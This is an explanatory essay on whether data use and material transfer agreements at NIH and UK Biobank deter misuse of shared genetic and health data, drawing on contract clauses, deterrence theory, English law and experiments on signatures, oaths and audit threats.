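# Do Legal Agreements with Users Deter Misuse of Shared Scientific Resources?

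## What the agreements say and who signs them

A data use agreement is a contract in which a researcher's institution promises how it will use, protect and delete data that another organisation shares with it. A material transfer agreement (MTA) governs the transfer of samples, such as blood or tissue, and other research materials. Biobanks, genome repositories and laboratories use these contracts when they let outsiders use their data or materials. They hope partly to deter misuse by making people expect to be caught and punished. A contract can also help simply by telling honest researchers what the rules are.

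Two contracts matter most here. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, requires a Data Use Certification from anyone who wants individual-level genetic data from its repositories. UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, requires a material transfer agreement (MTA), even when it supplies no samples. The name goes back to its *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012), which covered both. Its *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) covers data alone.

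### Why the sharing comes with conditions

Collecting genetic data is slow and expensive, and most genetic effects on common diseases are so small that only very large studies can detect them. UK Biobank recruited volunteers between 2006 and 2010, measured them, took samples and got their consent to follow their health records, according to a report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank 2026). In 2012 it opened the collection to academic and commercial researchers anywhere for health research in the public interest. In its Genomic Data Sharing Policy, NIH (2014) told investigators who generate large-scale human genomic data with its funding to deposit the data for others to reuse. Under an earlier policy, it had already approved nearly 21,000 requests from more than 3,300 investigators in 46 countries, according to NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing*.

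Tissue is harder to share because each experiment uses some of it up. UK Biobank wants anyone who receives a sample to turn it efficiently into data, which do not run out. Recipients must destroy or return any leftover tissue at the end of the project and may not pass samples on without approval.

The conditions start with what participants consented to. Some agreed only to research on one disease, so an institution that deposits data with NIH must certify which uses the participants' consent allows. Participants can also withdraw later. UK Biobank tells the institutions that hold its data when a volunteer does so, and they must act on the withdrawal.

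Privacy is the second concern. Both providers release de-identified data, meaning records about individuals without names or other direct identifiers. UK Biobank also removes details such as a rare occupation, and it gives each project its own set of participant codes so that two teams cannot join their files. Even with these protections, matching a genome with other data may identify someone. NIH cited the growing risk of re-identification as a reason for expecting consent even for data from de-identified specimens.

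Scientists who spent years assembling a collection also want credit for it. NIH used to give them a head start by letting others download the data at once but not publish for 12 months. It dropped that rule in 2014 because users found the dates hard to track and risked breaking the embargo by accident. Users must still acknowledge the depositors, the funder and the repository, a duty that also appears in NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct*. UK Biobank requires its name in the title or abstract of every paper and the project's application number in the acknowledgements, which also makes the papers easier to trace.

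The providers differ on commercial rights. NIH forbids users to sell its data but only urges them to avoid patent claims derived directly from the data. UK Biobank prohibits patents on genotype-phenotype data, which link genetic variants to traits and diseases, but lets researchers patent drugs or diagnostic tests they develop from those data.

### One request through NIH

A university geneticist might want to reuse data from an earlier heart study in dbGaP, NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. The study is under controlled access, so NIH releases the data only to approved applicants who have signed an agreement.

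The geneticist begins with a data access request. NIH accepts these only from principal investigators, meaning permanent staff at about the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist. A doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow has to work under someone who qualifies. The request includes one or two paragraphs describing the project, the names of the senior staff and the university's IT director, and a description of any cloud service the team will use. A collaborator at another university files a separate request with the same title and project description.

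A signing official with authority to bind the university legally then signs and submits the request. By doing so, the official vouches that the university has followed the relevant laws and policies, including ethics review where the project needs it. The official signs before the decision on the project because the agreement's terms are part of the request.

The request goes next to a data access committee, which reviews requests for controlled-access data and handles reported violations. The committee checks the proposed project against the limits that the depositing institution certified. It may also refuse a project that could seriously harm participants, the groups they belong to or US national security. If the committee approves the request, the agreement takes effect that day, and NIH posts the geneticist's name, university and project description on the public dbGaP website.

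Approval lasts one year. Before it expires, the geneticist must renew or close the project, and in both cases report on publications, inventions and any violations. A new research question needs a new request, even if the data stay the same. A geneticist who moves to another university has to close the project first and apply again from the new university.

Closing a project requires destroying every copy of the data, including derived files and anything stored in the cloud. The university may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum needed to satisfy its record-keeping rules, but may use it only to check results it has already reported. NIH relies on the researcher's online confirmation that the rest has been destroyed.

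UK Biobank's application procedure is similar up to the signature. Its epidemiologists review the proposal, the whole process takes 15 weeks on average, and UK Biobank refuses to negotiate any term of the contract. The lead researcher and somebody else with legal authority must both sign for each institution, but only the institution becomes a party. The lead researcher signs to confirm that they have read and understood the terms. In 2012 the lead researcher was a party too, as NIH's principal investigators still are.

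Doctoral students and analysts often do most of the work on the files, but they sign neither contract unless they are the lead researcher. UK Biobank allows students in that role, but NIH does not. NIH makes the university responsible for making sure they have read and accepted the terms, while UK Biobank treats their actions as the institution's own. So the people best placed to misuse the data have usually made no promise to the provider, and any deterrent has to reach them through an employer or supervisor.

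### The main clauses

The table compares the NIH text in force since January 2025 with UK Biobank's 2022 text.

| Subject | NIH's Data Use Certification | UK Biobank's MTA |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One year, renewable | Three years at first, renewable for one to three more at a time |
| Purpose | Only the project in the request | Only the approved project |
| Users | The lead researcher, named senior staff, the IT director and people working under them | The lead researcher and project team, the institution's affiliates, and outside data processors |
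| Onward sharing | None without NIH's written approval | None to anyone outside the permitted users |
| Re-identification | No attempt to identify or contact participants, and no reconstructing of faces | No attempt to identify or contact participants; immediate notice of any accidental identification |
| Reporting | Within 24 hours, then a written report within three business days | Within 24 hours for security incidents, suspected near misses included |
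| Inspection | NIH may investigate any incident | UK Biobank may audit after a suspected serious incident, at most once a year |
| End of project | Destroy the data, apart from the encrypted minimum | Destroy the data and confirm it in writing; the institution may keep its results |

Both providers also set security standards. UK Biobank expects institutions to treat its records as personal data even though it has de-identified them, to keep a written security policy, and to put a skilled person in charge of it. An institution that hires an outside firm to process the data must first check the firm's history, and UK Biobank names Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy notorious for its use of Facebook data, as a firm that would fail this check.

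UK Biobank can audit an institution only when it reasonably believes that a security breach or other serious incident has occurred, so it cannot carry out spot checks. Routine supervision consists of a yearly report in which the lead researcher confirms that the project still complies. If the report is not sent, access is suspended, and after three months UK Biobank may end the contract.

If an institution breaks its agreement, UK Biobank caps most liability at the access charge, which is now £500 plus tax for a student project. The cap does not apply to the breaches participants would fear most, such as passing the data on, identifying someone or causing a security incident. It would normally apply to a wrongful patent claim. NIH sets no liability amount, and each side is responsible for losses from its own activities.

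The more serious penalty is loss of access. NIH can cut a user off from all its controlled-access genomic datasets. UK Biobank can bar every researcher at a user's institution indefinitely, and can inform the regulators and the lead researcher's funders. For a university with several departments working on the data, such a ban is probably worse than a claim for damages. UK Biobank's volunteers cannot enforce the agreement, because its terms give no rights to people who are not parties to it.

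### Four kinds of misuse

A breach is any failure, careless or deliberate, to keep a term of the agreement. Misuse is narrower and means use of the resource for a purpose, or by a person, that the agreement forbids. An institution that never confirms deletion as required is in breach even if nobody uses its copy. Providers use these agreements to try to prevent four distinct problems.

Carelessness is the most ordinary cause of misuse. According to UK Biobank, a researcher typically publishes analysis code on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and uploads participants' records with it by mistake. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code. The researcher gains nothing from the mistake and may not know about it, so the threat of punishment can work only by making people check more carefully. Training and security rules seem better suited to preventing this.

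Use outside the approved project is deliberate. A team with a lawful copy of the data runs a different study on it, which might be health research that UK Biobank would have considered in the public interest, or might have no connection to health. The team doesn't send the data to anyone else, so the provider may find out only if the work is published. UK Biobank asks for a copy of each paper two weeks before publication, but a team that wants to hide its study can withhold the paper or never write one.

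When users share records with outsiders, it is often for convenience. The outsider may be a collaborator at another university who could have obtained approval but would rather not wait 15 weeks for it. The records are then held by an institution that has made no commitment to the provider.

Deliberate abuse means setting out to do what the agreement forbids and hiding it, for example by selling records or trying to identify a participant. In April 2026 UK Biobank discovered its volunteers' de-identified records for sale on a Chinese consumer website. Its oversight committee groups selling with any other transfer to an outsider. That makes sense legally, since the same clause forbids both, but a scientist who shares data as a favour to a colleague and a person who sells half a million health records are unlikely to respond to the same threats.

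The 24-hour reporting rule is most useful against carelessness, when an honest user notices the mistake and reports it. People who abuse data on purpose do not report themselves. The detection rate (the share of breaches the provider learns of) therefore probably varies a great deal between the four, and providers' published counts include only the breaches they detect.

### Handing over a copy or hosting the data

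Until 2020, each team approved by UK Biobank downloaded a copy of its data and worked on the team's own computers, as many users of NIH data still do. Once a team has a copy, the provider depends on the team's institution to guard it, limit its use and eventually delete it. NIH acknowledged in its 2014 policy that when participants withdraw their consent, it cannot retrieve some of the data it has already distributed.

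The alternative is a hosted platform, where users analyse data in a computing environment run by the provider and are not supposed to take individual records away. UK Biobank launched one in 2020, partly because whole genome sequences were too large to send out, and made it the default for new projects in 2024. A team that needs the data elsewhere must make a case to a committee, and even then it cannot download exome or genome sequences, according to UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption*.

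Users of the platform still sign the MTA because software cannot detect whether an analysis belongs to the approved project. But hosting the data lets the provider cut off access, which it could not do with copies on other people's computers. UK Biobank closed its platform to everyone in April 2026. Its chief executive, Collins (2026), then announced a phased reopening in *UKB-RAP*, limited to institutions that were up to date with their training, annual reports and deletion of old data. Compliance with these duties had previously depended on reminders.

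How much misuse a hosted platform prevents depends on what users can export from it. Researchers need to export their results, and a results file can contain individual records. An output check, which inspects files leaving the platform, is meant to catch those records. UK Biobank had no such check before the closure, so its ban on exporting individual records relied partly on technical blocks and partly on users' promises to comply.

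AI developers release models in the same two ways. They let anyone download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but they keep a hosted model to themselves and give users access to it over the internet.

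## When a contract should deter, in theory and in law

A provider that hands over a copy of its data cannot stop the user from misusing it later. It has to hope the user will decide misuse isn't worth the risk, and economists have a simple model of that decision.

### The deterrence inequality

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed how governments can reduce law-breaking by changing the chance that an offender faces punishment, or the punishment itself. The same reasoning applies to contracts. Suppose that misuse would bring a user a gain G, that punishment would cost the user L, and that the chance of punishment is p. The average cost of misuse is then p × L, and a user who cares only about averages will refrain when

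p × L > G

Suppose a company offers a postdoctoral researcher £5,000 to run a private analysis on data that the university obtained for another project. Punishment would end a career worth £100,000 to the researcher. The offer is attractive unless the chance of punishment exceeds 5,000 ÷ 100,000, or 5%. At 3%, the average loss is £3,000, which is less than the company's payment, but at 8% it is £8,000, which is more.

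It is hard to get p above 5% because p is the product of several probabilities. The provider must learn of the analysis, trace it to the researcher and get somebody to impose the penalty. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 40%, p is only 4%. If nobody publishes the study, the provider's chance of learning of it is probably below 20%.

The penalty also has to fall on the person who gains from the misuse. If the university pays the damages, they affect the researcher's own calculation only if the university passes on the cost. Where the liability cap in UK Biobank's agreement applies, damages capped at the £500 charge for a student project cannot outweigh a £5,000 gain, even if punishment is certain.

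The risk of uploading records by accident depends partly on how carefully people choose to check. Suppose a proper check of a code folder takes £50 worth of a researcher's time and removes a 1% chance of uploading records. If the provider would notice one upload in five, and the penalty is £10,000, skipping the check costs the researcher £20 on average, so a purely calculating researcher would skip it. Software that cut the cost of checking to £5 would change that, as would a much larger penalty, but the software seems easier to supply.

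Heavy penalties also discourage people from reporting their mistakes. If the penalty is £100,000, a researcher who discovers an accidental upload and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone else will notice faces an expected loss of £10,000 from keeping quiet. Reporting it is the better choice only if a reported mistake costs less than that. UK Biobank's agreement does not promise lighter treatment to those who report promptly.

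### Certainty and severity

In this simple model, a 5% chance of losing £100,000 deters exactly as much as a 50% chance of losing £10,000. Durlauf and Nagin use this property to compare the two approaches to crime, holding the product of chance and sentence constant and asking which combination works better.

Research on crime suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, of a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin later specified in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension is the effective deterrent, whatever the severity of the consequences. Tyler (2024), reviewing a similar literature, ranks the speed of punishment second and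 its severity last.

According to NIJ, harsher penalties work poorly partly because offenders know little about the sanctions for particular crimes. A doctoral student who has never read the data use agreement knows similarly little about its penalties. Speed probably matters because people discount a penalty that may arrive years later. If these findings carry over to research data, a provider would do better to spend money on audits and searches for leaked files than to threaten larger damages.

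The findings may not carry over completely. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary crime and prison sentences, and adding years to a long sentence is a poor test of whether a moderate penalty deters more than a trivial one. Scientists also have more to lose than most offenders and can learn the rules more easily. Certainty of being caught cannot deter on its own, because a user who is sure there will be no penalty has no reason to stop. Tyler concludes only that people's estimates of risk often influence whether they break rules.

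### What a court can order

If a user breaks the agreement, the provider can ask a court for damages. Under English law, which governs UK Biobank's agreement, damages are meant to put the provider in the position it would have been in if the user had kept the promise. The provider has to prove its loss. It could probably recover the cost of investigating the breach or writing to participants. But if a team runs an unapproved study on data it lawfully holds, the provider may have no financial loss to prove.

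The largest loss to a biobank is likely to be trust, which is hard to price. UK Biobank's agreement excludes claims for lost reputation after ordinary breaches. Neither that exclusion nor the cap seems to apply to serious breaches, but UK Biobank would still have to put a figure on the damage.

English courts do not award punitive damages for breach of contract. In exceptional cases they can take away the profits from a breach, as the House of Lords did in 2000 with royalties owed to the former spy George Blake, who had published a memoir in breach of his promise of secrecy. A provider could instead write a fixed payment for breach into the contract. In 2015 the UK's highest court upheld an £85 parking charge although the overstaying driver had caused the operator no direct loss. A modest payment for late deletion of data might therefore survive a challenge, but a sum out of all proportion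 to the provider's legitimate interest in prompt deletion would not. UK Biobank's agreement sets no fixed payment.

A regulator can punish a careless institution even when the provider, suing over the same incident, could recover only its losses. Rose (2026), in *Law firm fails in appeal against £60k fine for major data breach*, reports that a tribunal upheld a £60,000 fine on a law firm and thought its deterrent element justified.

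An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. It is more threatening than damages because anyone who defies it risks a fine or prison for contempt of court. It can also come quickly. A dispute under UK Biobank's agreement normally goes through talks, senior managers and mediation, which could take ten weeks or more, but either side can ask an English court for an urgent injunction without waiting.

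The provider still needs to know whom to name in the order and to act before the data spread, because no court can recall files that strangers have copied. After records appeared for sale in April 2026, UK Biobank relied on takedown notices and government help to remove the listings. medConfidential (2026), a British campaign group for medical privacy, argues that takedown requests to websites were a last resort for an organisation that had lost control of its data.

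An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, often including claims by outsiders. UK Biobank's agreement has no separate indemnity, but an institution's unlimited liability for serious breaches has much the same effect. Either arrangement gives a university a reason to supervise its staff, though a weaker one if an insurer pays.

Termination is simpler because the provider can use it without going to court. UK Biobank may end the agreement at once for use outside the approved project or for sharing with outsiders, but it generally allows ten days to fix breaches that can be fixed. Termination alone does little to deter a team that has already finished or that secretly keeps its own copy. A ban on future access is a stronger threat to anyone who expects to need the data again.

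### Who can sue, and whom

UK Biobank's volunteers have the most at stake in a leak but normally cannot enforce its agreement. An exception applies when UK Biobank sends records to a country whose data protection the UK has not recognised as adequate. The agreement then incorporates standard clauses for international transfers, which prevail over its other terms and let volunteers enforce many of the duties. A volunteer may therefore have a contractual claim against a hospital in China but not against a university in London.

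Volunteers may also have claims under data protection law, whether or not they are parties to a contract. UK Biobank's agreement treats the receiving institution as separately responsible for complying with that law, so a volunteer could sue the institution directly. The law is unsettled on how much harm a claimant must show. The UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) concerns police officers whose pension statements were sent to out-of-date addresses. Only 14 of the 432 had an arguable case that someone had read their statement, but the Court of Appeal revived the others' claims too. The pension administrator appealed, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court heard argument on whether compensation requires a minimum level of seriousness.

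Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* think the case could make mass claims possible again. Even £100 for each of 500,000 volunteers would total £50 million, which a university could not treat as a routine expense. But a biobank volunteer would also have difficulty showing that records without names count as personal data.

Suing the person responsible is even harder, because UK Biobank has no contract with a student who misuses the data. Our Future Health, a newer British health research programme, has separate terms for each researcher who registers (*Registered Researcher Terms & Conditions*, 2025). This solves part of the problem, but a person who borrows a registered colleague's login still hasn't agreed to any terms.

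Criminal law applies whether or not a user has signed an agreement. In the UK, it is an offence to obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them, and a separate offence to re-identify de-identified data. According to UK Biobank, the regulator's criminal investigators began an inquiry after the April 2026 listings. These offences carry fines, not prison, and prosecutors can pursue only offenders within reach of a British court.

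Civil claims are also harder to enforce abroad. UK Biobank's agreement sends disputes exclusively to the English courts, but an institution abroad with no assets in Britain can ignore their judgment unless a court in its own country agrees to enforce it. Nature's *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) includes a call for an international accord that would combine real-time auditing with legal accountability and proportionate sanctions, which no existing agreement does.

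### Keeping bargains without the courts

Contracts may still deter, because businesses depend on them even though they seldom sue over them. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) draws on interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. None of the purchasing agents and sales managers Macaulay asked had ever taken a contract dispute through a complete trial. One law firm with over 40 lawyers and many commercial clients handled only about six contract trials a year. One packaging manufacturer kept trading even though it found that three-quarters of its 1953 orders had produced no agreement on terms or no binding contract.

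Macaulay's explanation was that other pressures led businesses to keep their commitments. People in business believed that commitments should be kept. Salespeople who had to face angry customers put pressure on the production staff, who could lose their jobs if they failed too often. Buyers and sellers wanted to deal with each other again, and word of bad conduct spread through trade associations and country clubs. Suing was expensive, tended to end the relationship and might bring "vindication but not much money". The cases that reached the higher courts often came from dealers who had no relationship left to protect because the manufacturer had already cancelled their franchise.

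Scientists are open to similar pressures. They need references, grants, collaborators and journals, and a university can dismiss them. UK Biobank can use these pressures without suing, because it has the right to report a serious breach to an institution's managers and the lead researcher's funders. It can also make a stronger threat than most of Macaulay's sellers by banning a researcher, because a customer can buy steel elsewhere but no other collection is quite like UK Biobank's.

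Data sharing, however, differs in important ways from the business dealings Macaulay studied. He noted that buyers can usually test a product to see whether it is what they ordered, but a data provider has no such test for how people use its data. Some of his buyers and sellers had known each other for 25 years, whereas UK Biobank can hardly know most of the 28,582 researchers it emailed when it closed its platform. A buyer can also withhold payment until the seller performs. A provider that hosts its data can similarly cut off access, but one that releases a full copy has nothing left to withhold. Scientists who misuse data therefore seem likely to suffer damage to their reputations once someone exposes them, but concern for reputation does little to bring misuse to light.

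Macaulay called his findings preliminary and warned that his sample might be biased. In a later small set of interviews, Bozovic and Hadfield also found that companies relied on informal enforcement, but these companies took legal advice, customised their contracts and consulted them when problems arose. This suggests that a contract can be useful even if it never reaches court, because it defines a breach for everyone and so gives an employer or funder something definite to act on.

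### What each mechanism should reach

Applied to the four kinds of misuse, these arguments give different predictions for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Misuse it could reach | Misuse it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules and training | Carelessness; sharing for convenience by people who did not know the rule | Deliberate abuse |
| Damages and indemnities | Carelessness and sharing, if they lead institutions to supervise staff | Use outside the project, where loss is hard to prove; abuse by individuals who would not have to pay |
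| Injunctions | Further spread after an accidental upload or a transfer to a known outsider | Anything undetected; sellers beyond the court's reach |
| Termination and bans | Use outside the project and sharing, among teams that need the data again | Carelessness; people who are leaving research |
| Employers, funders and reputation | All deliberate misuse by career scientists, if it comes to light | Outsiders and temporary staff; sharing that colleagues regard as harmless |
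| Fines and prosecution | Careless institutions; deliberate abuse by people within reach | Use outside the project that nobody discovers |

Some of these predictions are easy to misjudge from records alone. A provider that starts looking harder for misuse should deter some of it but also find more of what remains, so its count of violations may rise while misuse falls. Bigger penalties without better detection should change little. Reminders of monitoring should work better than reminders of punishment, and experiments on warnings can test this. The threat of a ban should not stop careless uploads, but software that makes checking easy should reduce them. Most people who sell data are likely to be those with little to lose in science, such as temporary staff. If Macaulay's franchise dealers are a guide, providers and users should rarely sue each other unless they have given up on working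 together.

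## What experiments and surveys show about signed promises

No randomised trial of a data use agreement or a material transfer agreement (MTA) has turned up. Such a trial would give the same records to two groups of research teams, bind only one group by contract, and count the misuse in each. A biobank could hardly run one, because its volunteers gave their data on the understanding that users would face conditions.

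The trial would also have to be very large. If 2% of teams would misuse the data without a contract and the contract halves that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 teams per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the provider discovers every case. If the provider discovers only one case in five, the trial would need nearly 12,000 teams per group.

The existing experiments tested online volunteers, computer intruders and Danish taxpayers. Surveys have covered the scientists who are supposed to sign these agreements and the committees that supervise them.

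### Ticking a box

The closest experiment concerns the terms people accept online. *An Experimental Test of the Effectiveness of Terms & Conditions* (2013), a working paper by the law professor Eigen, describes a 30-second poll that ran in the week before the 2012 US presidential election. Anyone who answered six questions received an Amazon code worth $1 or $2, without giving a name or an email address. People could easily go back for another code, but Eigen's software recognised returning visitors, partly by their internet addresses, and shut each of them out after four rounds.

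Each of the 907 participants saw one of six start pages, chosen at random. Five of the pages included a notice that nothing technically stopped people from repeating the poll, followed by a message meant to discourage them from doing so.

| What the start page did | Share who took the poll only once |
|---|---|
| Asked for nothing and did not mention the loophole (control) | 76% |
| Asked people not to repeat the poll | 74.5% |
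| Had people tick a box promising not to repeat it | 77% |
| Warned that repeating it was fraud | 72% |
| Told people that the researchers trusted them not to repeat it | 80% |
| Had people tick a box accepting a scrolling set of terms | 65% |

People who accepted the terms did worst, although the text beside their box also included a promise not to take the survey more than once. They kept that promise less often than the group that made it without a legal document above it.

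With about 150 people on each page, the true size of that 12-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. The terms group also did worse than the control group by more than chance would easily explain, but not clearly worse than the people warned about fraud. Neither the promise nor the expression of trust clearly beat the control page. However, the control page is an awkward baseline because it did not mention the loophole, and some of its visitors may never have thought of going back. The experiment provides stronger evidence against legal boilerplate than for promises.

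There are other reasons for caution. The adverts for the poll stressed that it required no personal details, so they may have attracted people who dislike small print, as Eigen acknowledges. The lines of the terms visible without scrolling also named researchers at Northwestern University, so some people in that group may have guessed they were in an experiment and felt less guilty about taking the money.

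Eigen's payment results fit badly with the deterrence model, in which a larger gain makes misuse more tempting. Of the people offered $2 a time, 77% stopped after one poll, compared with 70% of those offered $1. People who felt well paid may have been less inclined to cheat. However, Eigen paid the higher rate on the first two days and then cut it to save money, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

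Eigen's participants were anonymous, expected never to deal with the pollsters again, and faced no stated penalty, even on the page that mentioned fraud. A principal investigator using NIH data, by contrast, is named on a public website and must ask NIH for renewal every year. Eigen's participants were more like a doctoral student who clicks through an acknowledgement page to start work on a supervisor's dataset. For that student, a single plain sentence ("I will not copy these records to anyone outside this project") would probably work at least as well as a link to the full agreement, and possibly better.

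### Whether people read the terms

A promise can guide people only if they know what they promised. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would take about half an hour to read, and 74% skipped it by choosing a quick-join button. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

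Of the participants, 97% agreed to the privacy policy and 93% to the terms. The terms contained two trap clauses, one passing users' data to employers and the US National Security Agency and the other requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed them.

Data use agreements get more careful readers than a social network's terms, at least at first, because a university pays contract staff to read what it signs and has much more at stake than a new user does. The people who will open the files are harder to reach. *Toward ethical provenance tracking* (2025), a review of data access agreements that also proposes a model text, lists the common ways to reach them. Many agreements require the principal investigator to supervise the team, and many require team members to read and acknowledge the terms.

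An acknowledgement of that kind is hard to distinguish from NameDrop's box. It gives the university useful evidence if it later disciplines a student, but it is poor evidence that the student knows the rule against uploading records with analysis code, or what happens to people who break it. A provider that wants to know could ask three or four questions about the rules before opening the account, and refuse access to anyone who gets them wrong. Unlike a ticked box, a quiz would measure knowledge, though none of the experiments here tested one.

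### Signatures and oaths

For several years the best-known finding about signatures was that people cheat less if they sign an honesty statement before filling in a form rather than after. Shu and four co-authors reported this in 2012, reasoning that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to lie. Their paper described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment on 13,488 car insurance customers. Governments tried putting the signature first on their own forms.

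Larger tests did not reproduce the 2012 finding that people report more honestly when they sign at the beginning of a form instead of the end. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 people and found no effect in any. The last directly repeated the first 2012 experiment, in which people reported their own earnings from a puzzle task and claimed travel expenses on a mock tax form. The original had about 30 people in each group and found a difference of roughly one standard deviation in claimed earnings, which is very large for moving a signature. The repeat had 1,235 people, which gave it a good chance of detecting an effect a tenth of that size, but it found none.

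Kristal and colleagues, including all five original authors, also re-examined the insurance data. Before the experiment started, customers assigned to sign at the top had about 15,000 fewer miles on their cars, on average, than the others. Random assignment of 13,488 people would almost never produce such a gap. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, as the paper's co-author Nina Mazar records in Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* (2023).

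The timing of the signature matters less to data providers, because scientists sign before they get the data. Providers would like to know whether signing helps at all, and there is very little evidence on that. The first experiment of 2012 and the first of the 2020 studies both included people who signed nothing, and they behaved much like people who signed at the end. An experiment left out of the 2012 paper found less cheating among people who signed first than among people who saw no honesty statement. Kristal and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion from these mixed results, and they were probably right.

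In the repeat experiment, 56% of the people who signed at the end cheated, even though they were signing a statement that the form was correct. They could gain up to $42 and had little reason to fear punishment. A signature seems to leave a lot of room for dishonesty when there is no prospect of checking.

The content of a promise may matter more than its position. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, asked 44 researchers to propose and select honesty oaths, and tested 21 of the oaths against no oath. Their 21,506 British and American participants played an online game in which they could evade tax for real money. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven did not.

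This study is by far the best evidence that a bare promise can change behaviour. It had nearly 1,000 people per version, if they were evenly spread, compared with 150 in Eigen's poll, which was too small to reliably detect a 5-point improvement. The modest benefit of the more effective oaths is therefore consistent with Eigen's failure to find that a promise worked better than the control page.

According to a *Management summary* of the oath study, neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, although the experts did somewhat better. Providers word their agreements for legal reasons, and if 44 researchers who study dishonesty could not reliably identify the most effective wording, a university's lawyers are unlikely to choose it by chance.

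It is hard to say how much of the gain would carry over to a laboratory. The players took the oath themselves, shortly before they had a chance to cheat. By contrast, an official signs a data use agreement on behalf of a team, and the chance to misuse the data may come two years later, to an analyst who joined after the signing. On the other hand, scientists might take an oath more seriously than the players did, because selling health records betrays the people who volunteered them, while cheating in an online game does little harm.

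A hosted platform could come closer to the experiment's conditions by showing each user a short promise at login or just before an export. This would cost almost nothing, and the provider could randomly vary the wording to see which version led to the fewest blocked files. It would do little to stop someone who has already decided to sell the data, because that person can make the promise falsely.

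### Warnings and threatened audits

Strictly speaking, deterrence requires a threat, and criminologists have tested one on people who were already breaking the law. Maimon and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up decoy computers to attract intruders. Some displayed a warning banner after an intruder got in, and others did not. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions; the second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

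The banner shortened intrusions but did not make them less frequent or make intruders leave at once. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders keep offending but limit what they do to reduce their risk. The effect on repeat visits was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth, which are presumably more useful to an intruder.

Shorter visits are not necessarily less harmful. In a related experiment by Maimon and co-authors, summarised in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions. Shorter visits help data providers even less, because someone who copies a whole dataset in ten minutes does as much damage as someone who takes an hour.

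Scientists with approved access will probably respond to warnings more than anonymous intruders do, since the provider knows their names and can reach their employers. The decoy experiments therefore probably understate how well warnings work on these scientists. They still suggest that a standard warning can't replace a limit on what people can take away, and that its effect may be weakest where people have the most to gain.

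Tax authorities can make a more specific threat. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment on over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

The results depended on who reported the income. Danish employers and banks report much of what people earn directly to the tax authority, and evasion on that income was close to zero. Evasion was substantial on income that people declared themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. The earlier audits and the threatening letters both led people to declare more of this self-reported income, but neither affected income that others had already reported. Most Danes seem to pay their taxes largely because they have little opportunity to evade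 them.

Compliance with a data use agreement resembles self-reported income, since the provider mostly has to take the user's word for it. If the Danish pattern holds, a credible threat of audit should change behaviour here. A hosted platform records what users do, much as a bank reports interest, so it relies less on users' honesty.

The letters announced scrutiny but not a heavier penalty, and they worked. This fits the prediction that reminders of monitoring should work better than reminders of punishment, but the experiment did not compare the two kinds of letter, so it cannot show which would have worked better.

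The Danish method is hard to copy for two reasons. First, a tax auditor can compare a return with invoices and bank statements, but someone auditing a university has to establish that an analysis never happened or that no copy of the data survives on an old laptop. The threat of an audit is less effective when the auditor is less likely to find a violation. Second, a provider needs the right to audit at random, which UK Biobank's agreement does not give it.

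If UK Biobank gave itself that right, it could run the missing experiment, or something close to it. It could write to a random half of the institutions holding old copies, tell them it will inspect some of them within the year, and count how many in each half report late deletions or past breaches. Nobody would lose protection, because every institution would remain under contract. A few hundred institutions might be enough, since late deletion is likely to be much more common than the sale of records.

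### How biologists treat the paperwork

For *Patents versus patenting* (2009), Lei, Juneja and Wright surveyed agricultural biologists at three University of California campuses and the University of Arizona in 2005. Only a quarter replied, leaving 85 usable responses, but the respondents did not appear unusual in their publications or patents. Most of them often exchanged research tools such as DNA constructs, cell lines and seeds. Over five years, 66 of them had supplied tools to others a total of 1,224 times.

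By then universities had generally made MTAs compulsory for such exchanges, but the biologists mostly ignored the rule. They used formal agreements in only 21% of the cases in which they gave tools to other academics, and only a third of those who supplied academics had used any MTA. Even among the 22 who sent tools to companies, half had never used a formal agreement.

Academics reported formal agreements more often for tools they received than for tools they sent. Formal agreements covered 48% of the tools that came from other academics, and 25 of the 31 people who received tools from industry reported them. The reason for the difference between receiving and sending is unclear, but Lei and colleagues suggest that people remember an informal transfer better when they sent the tool.

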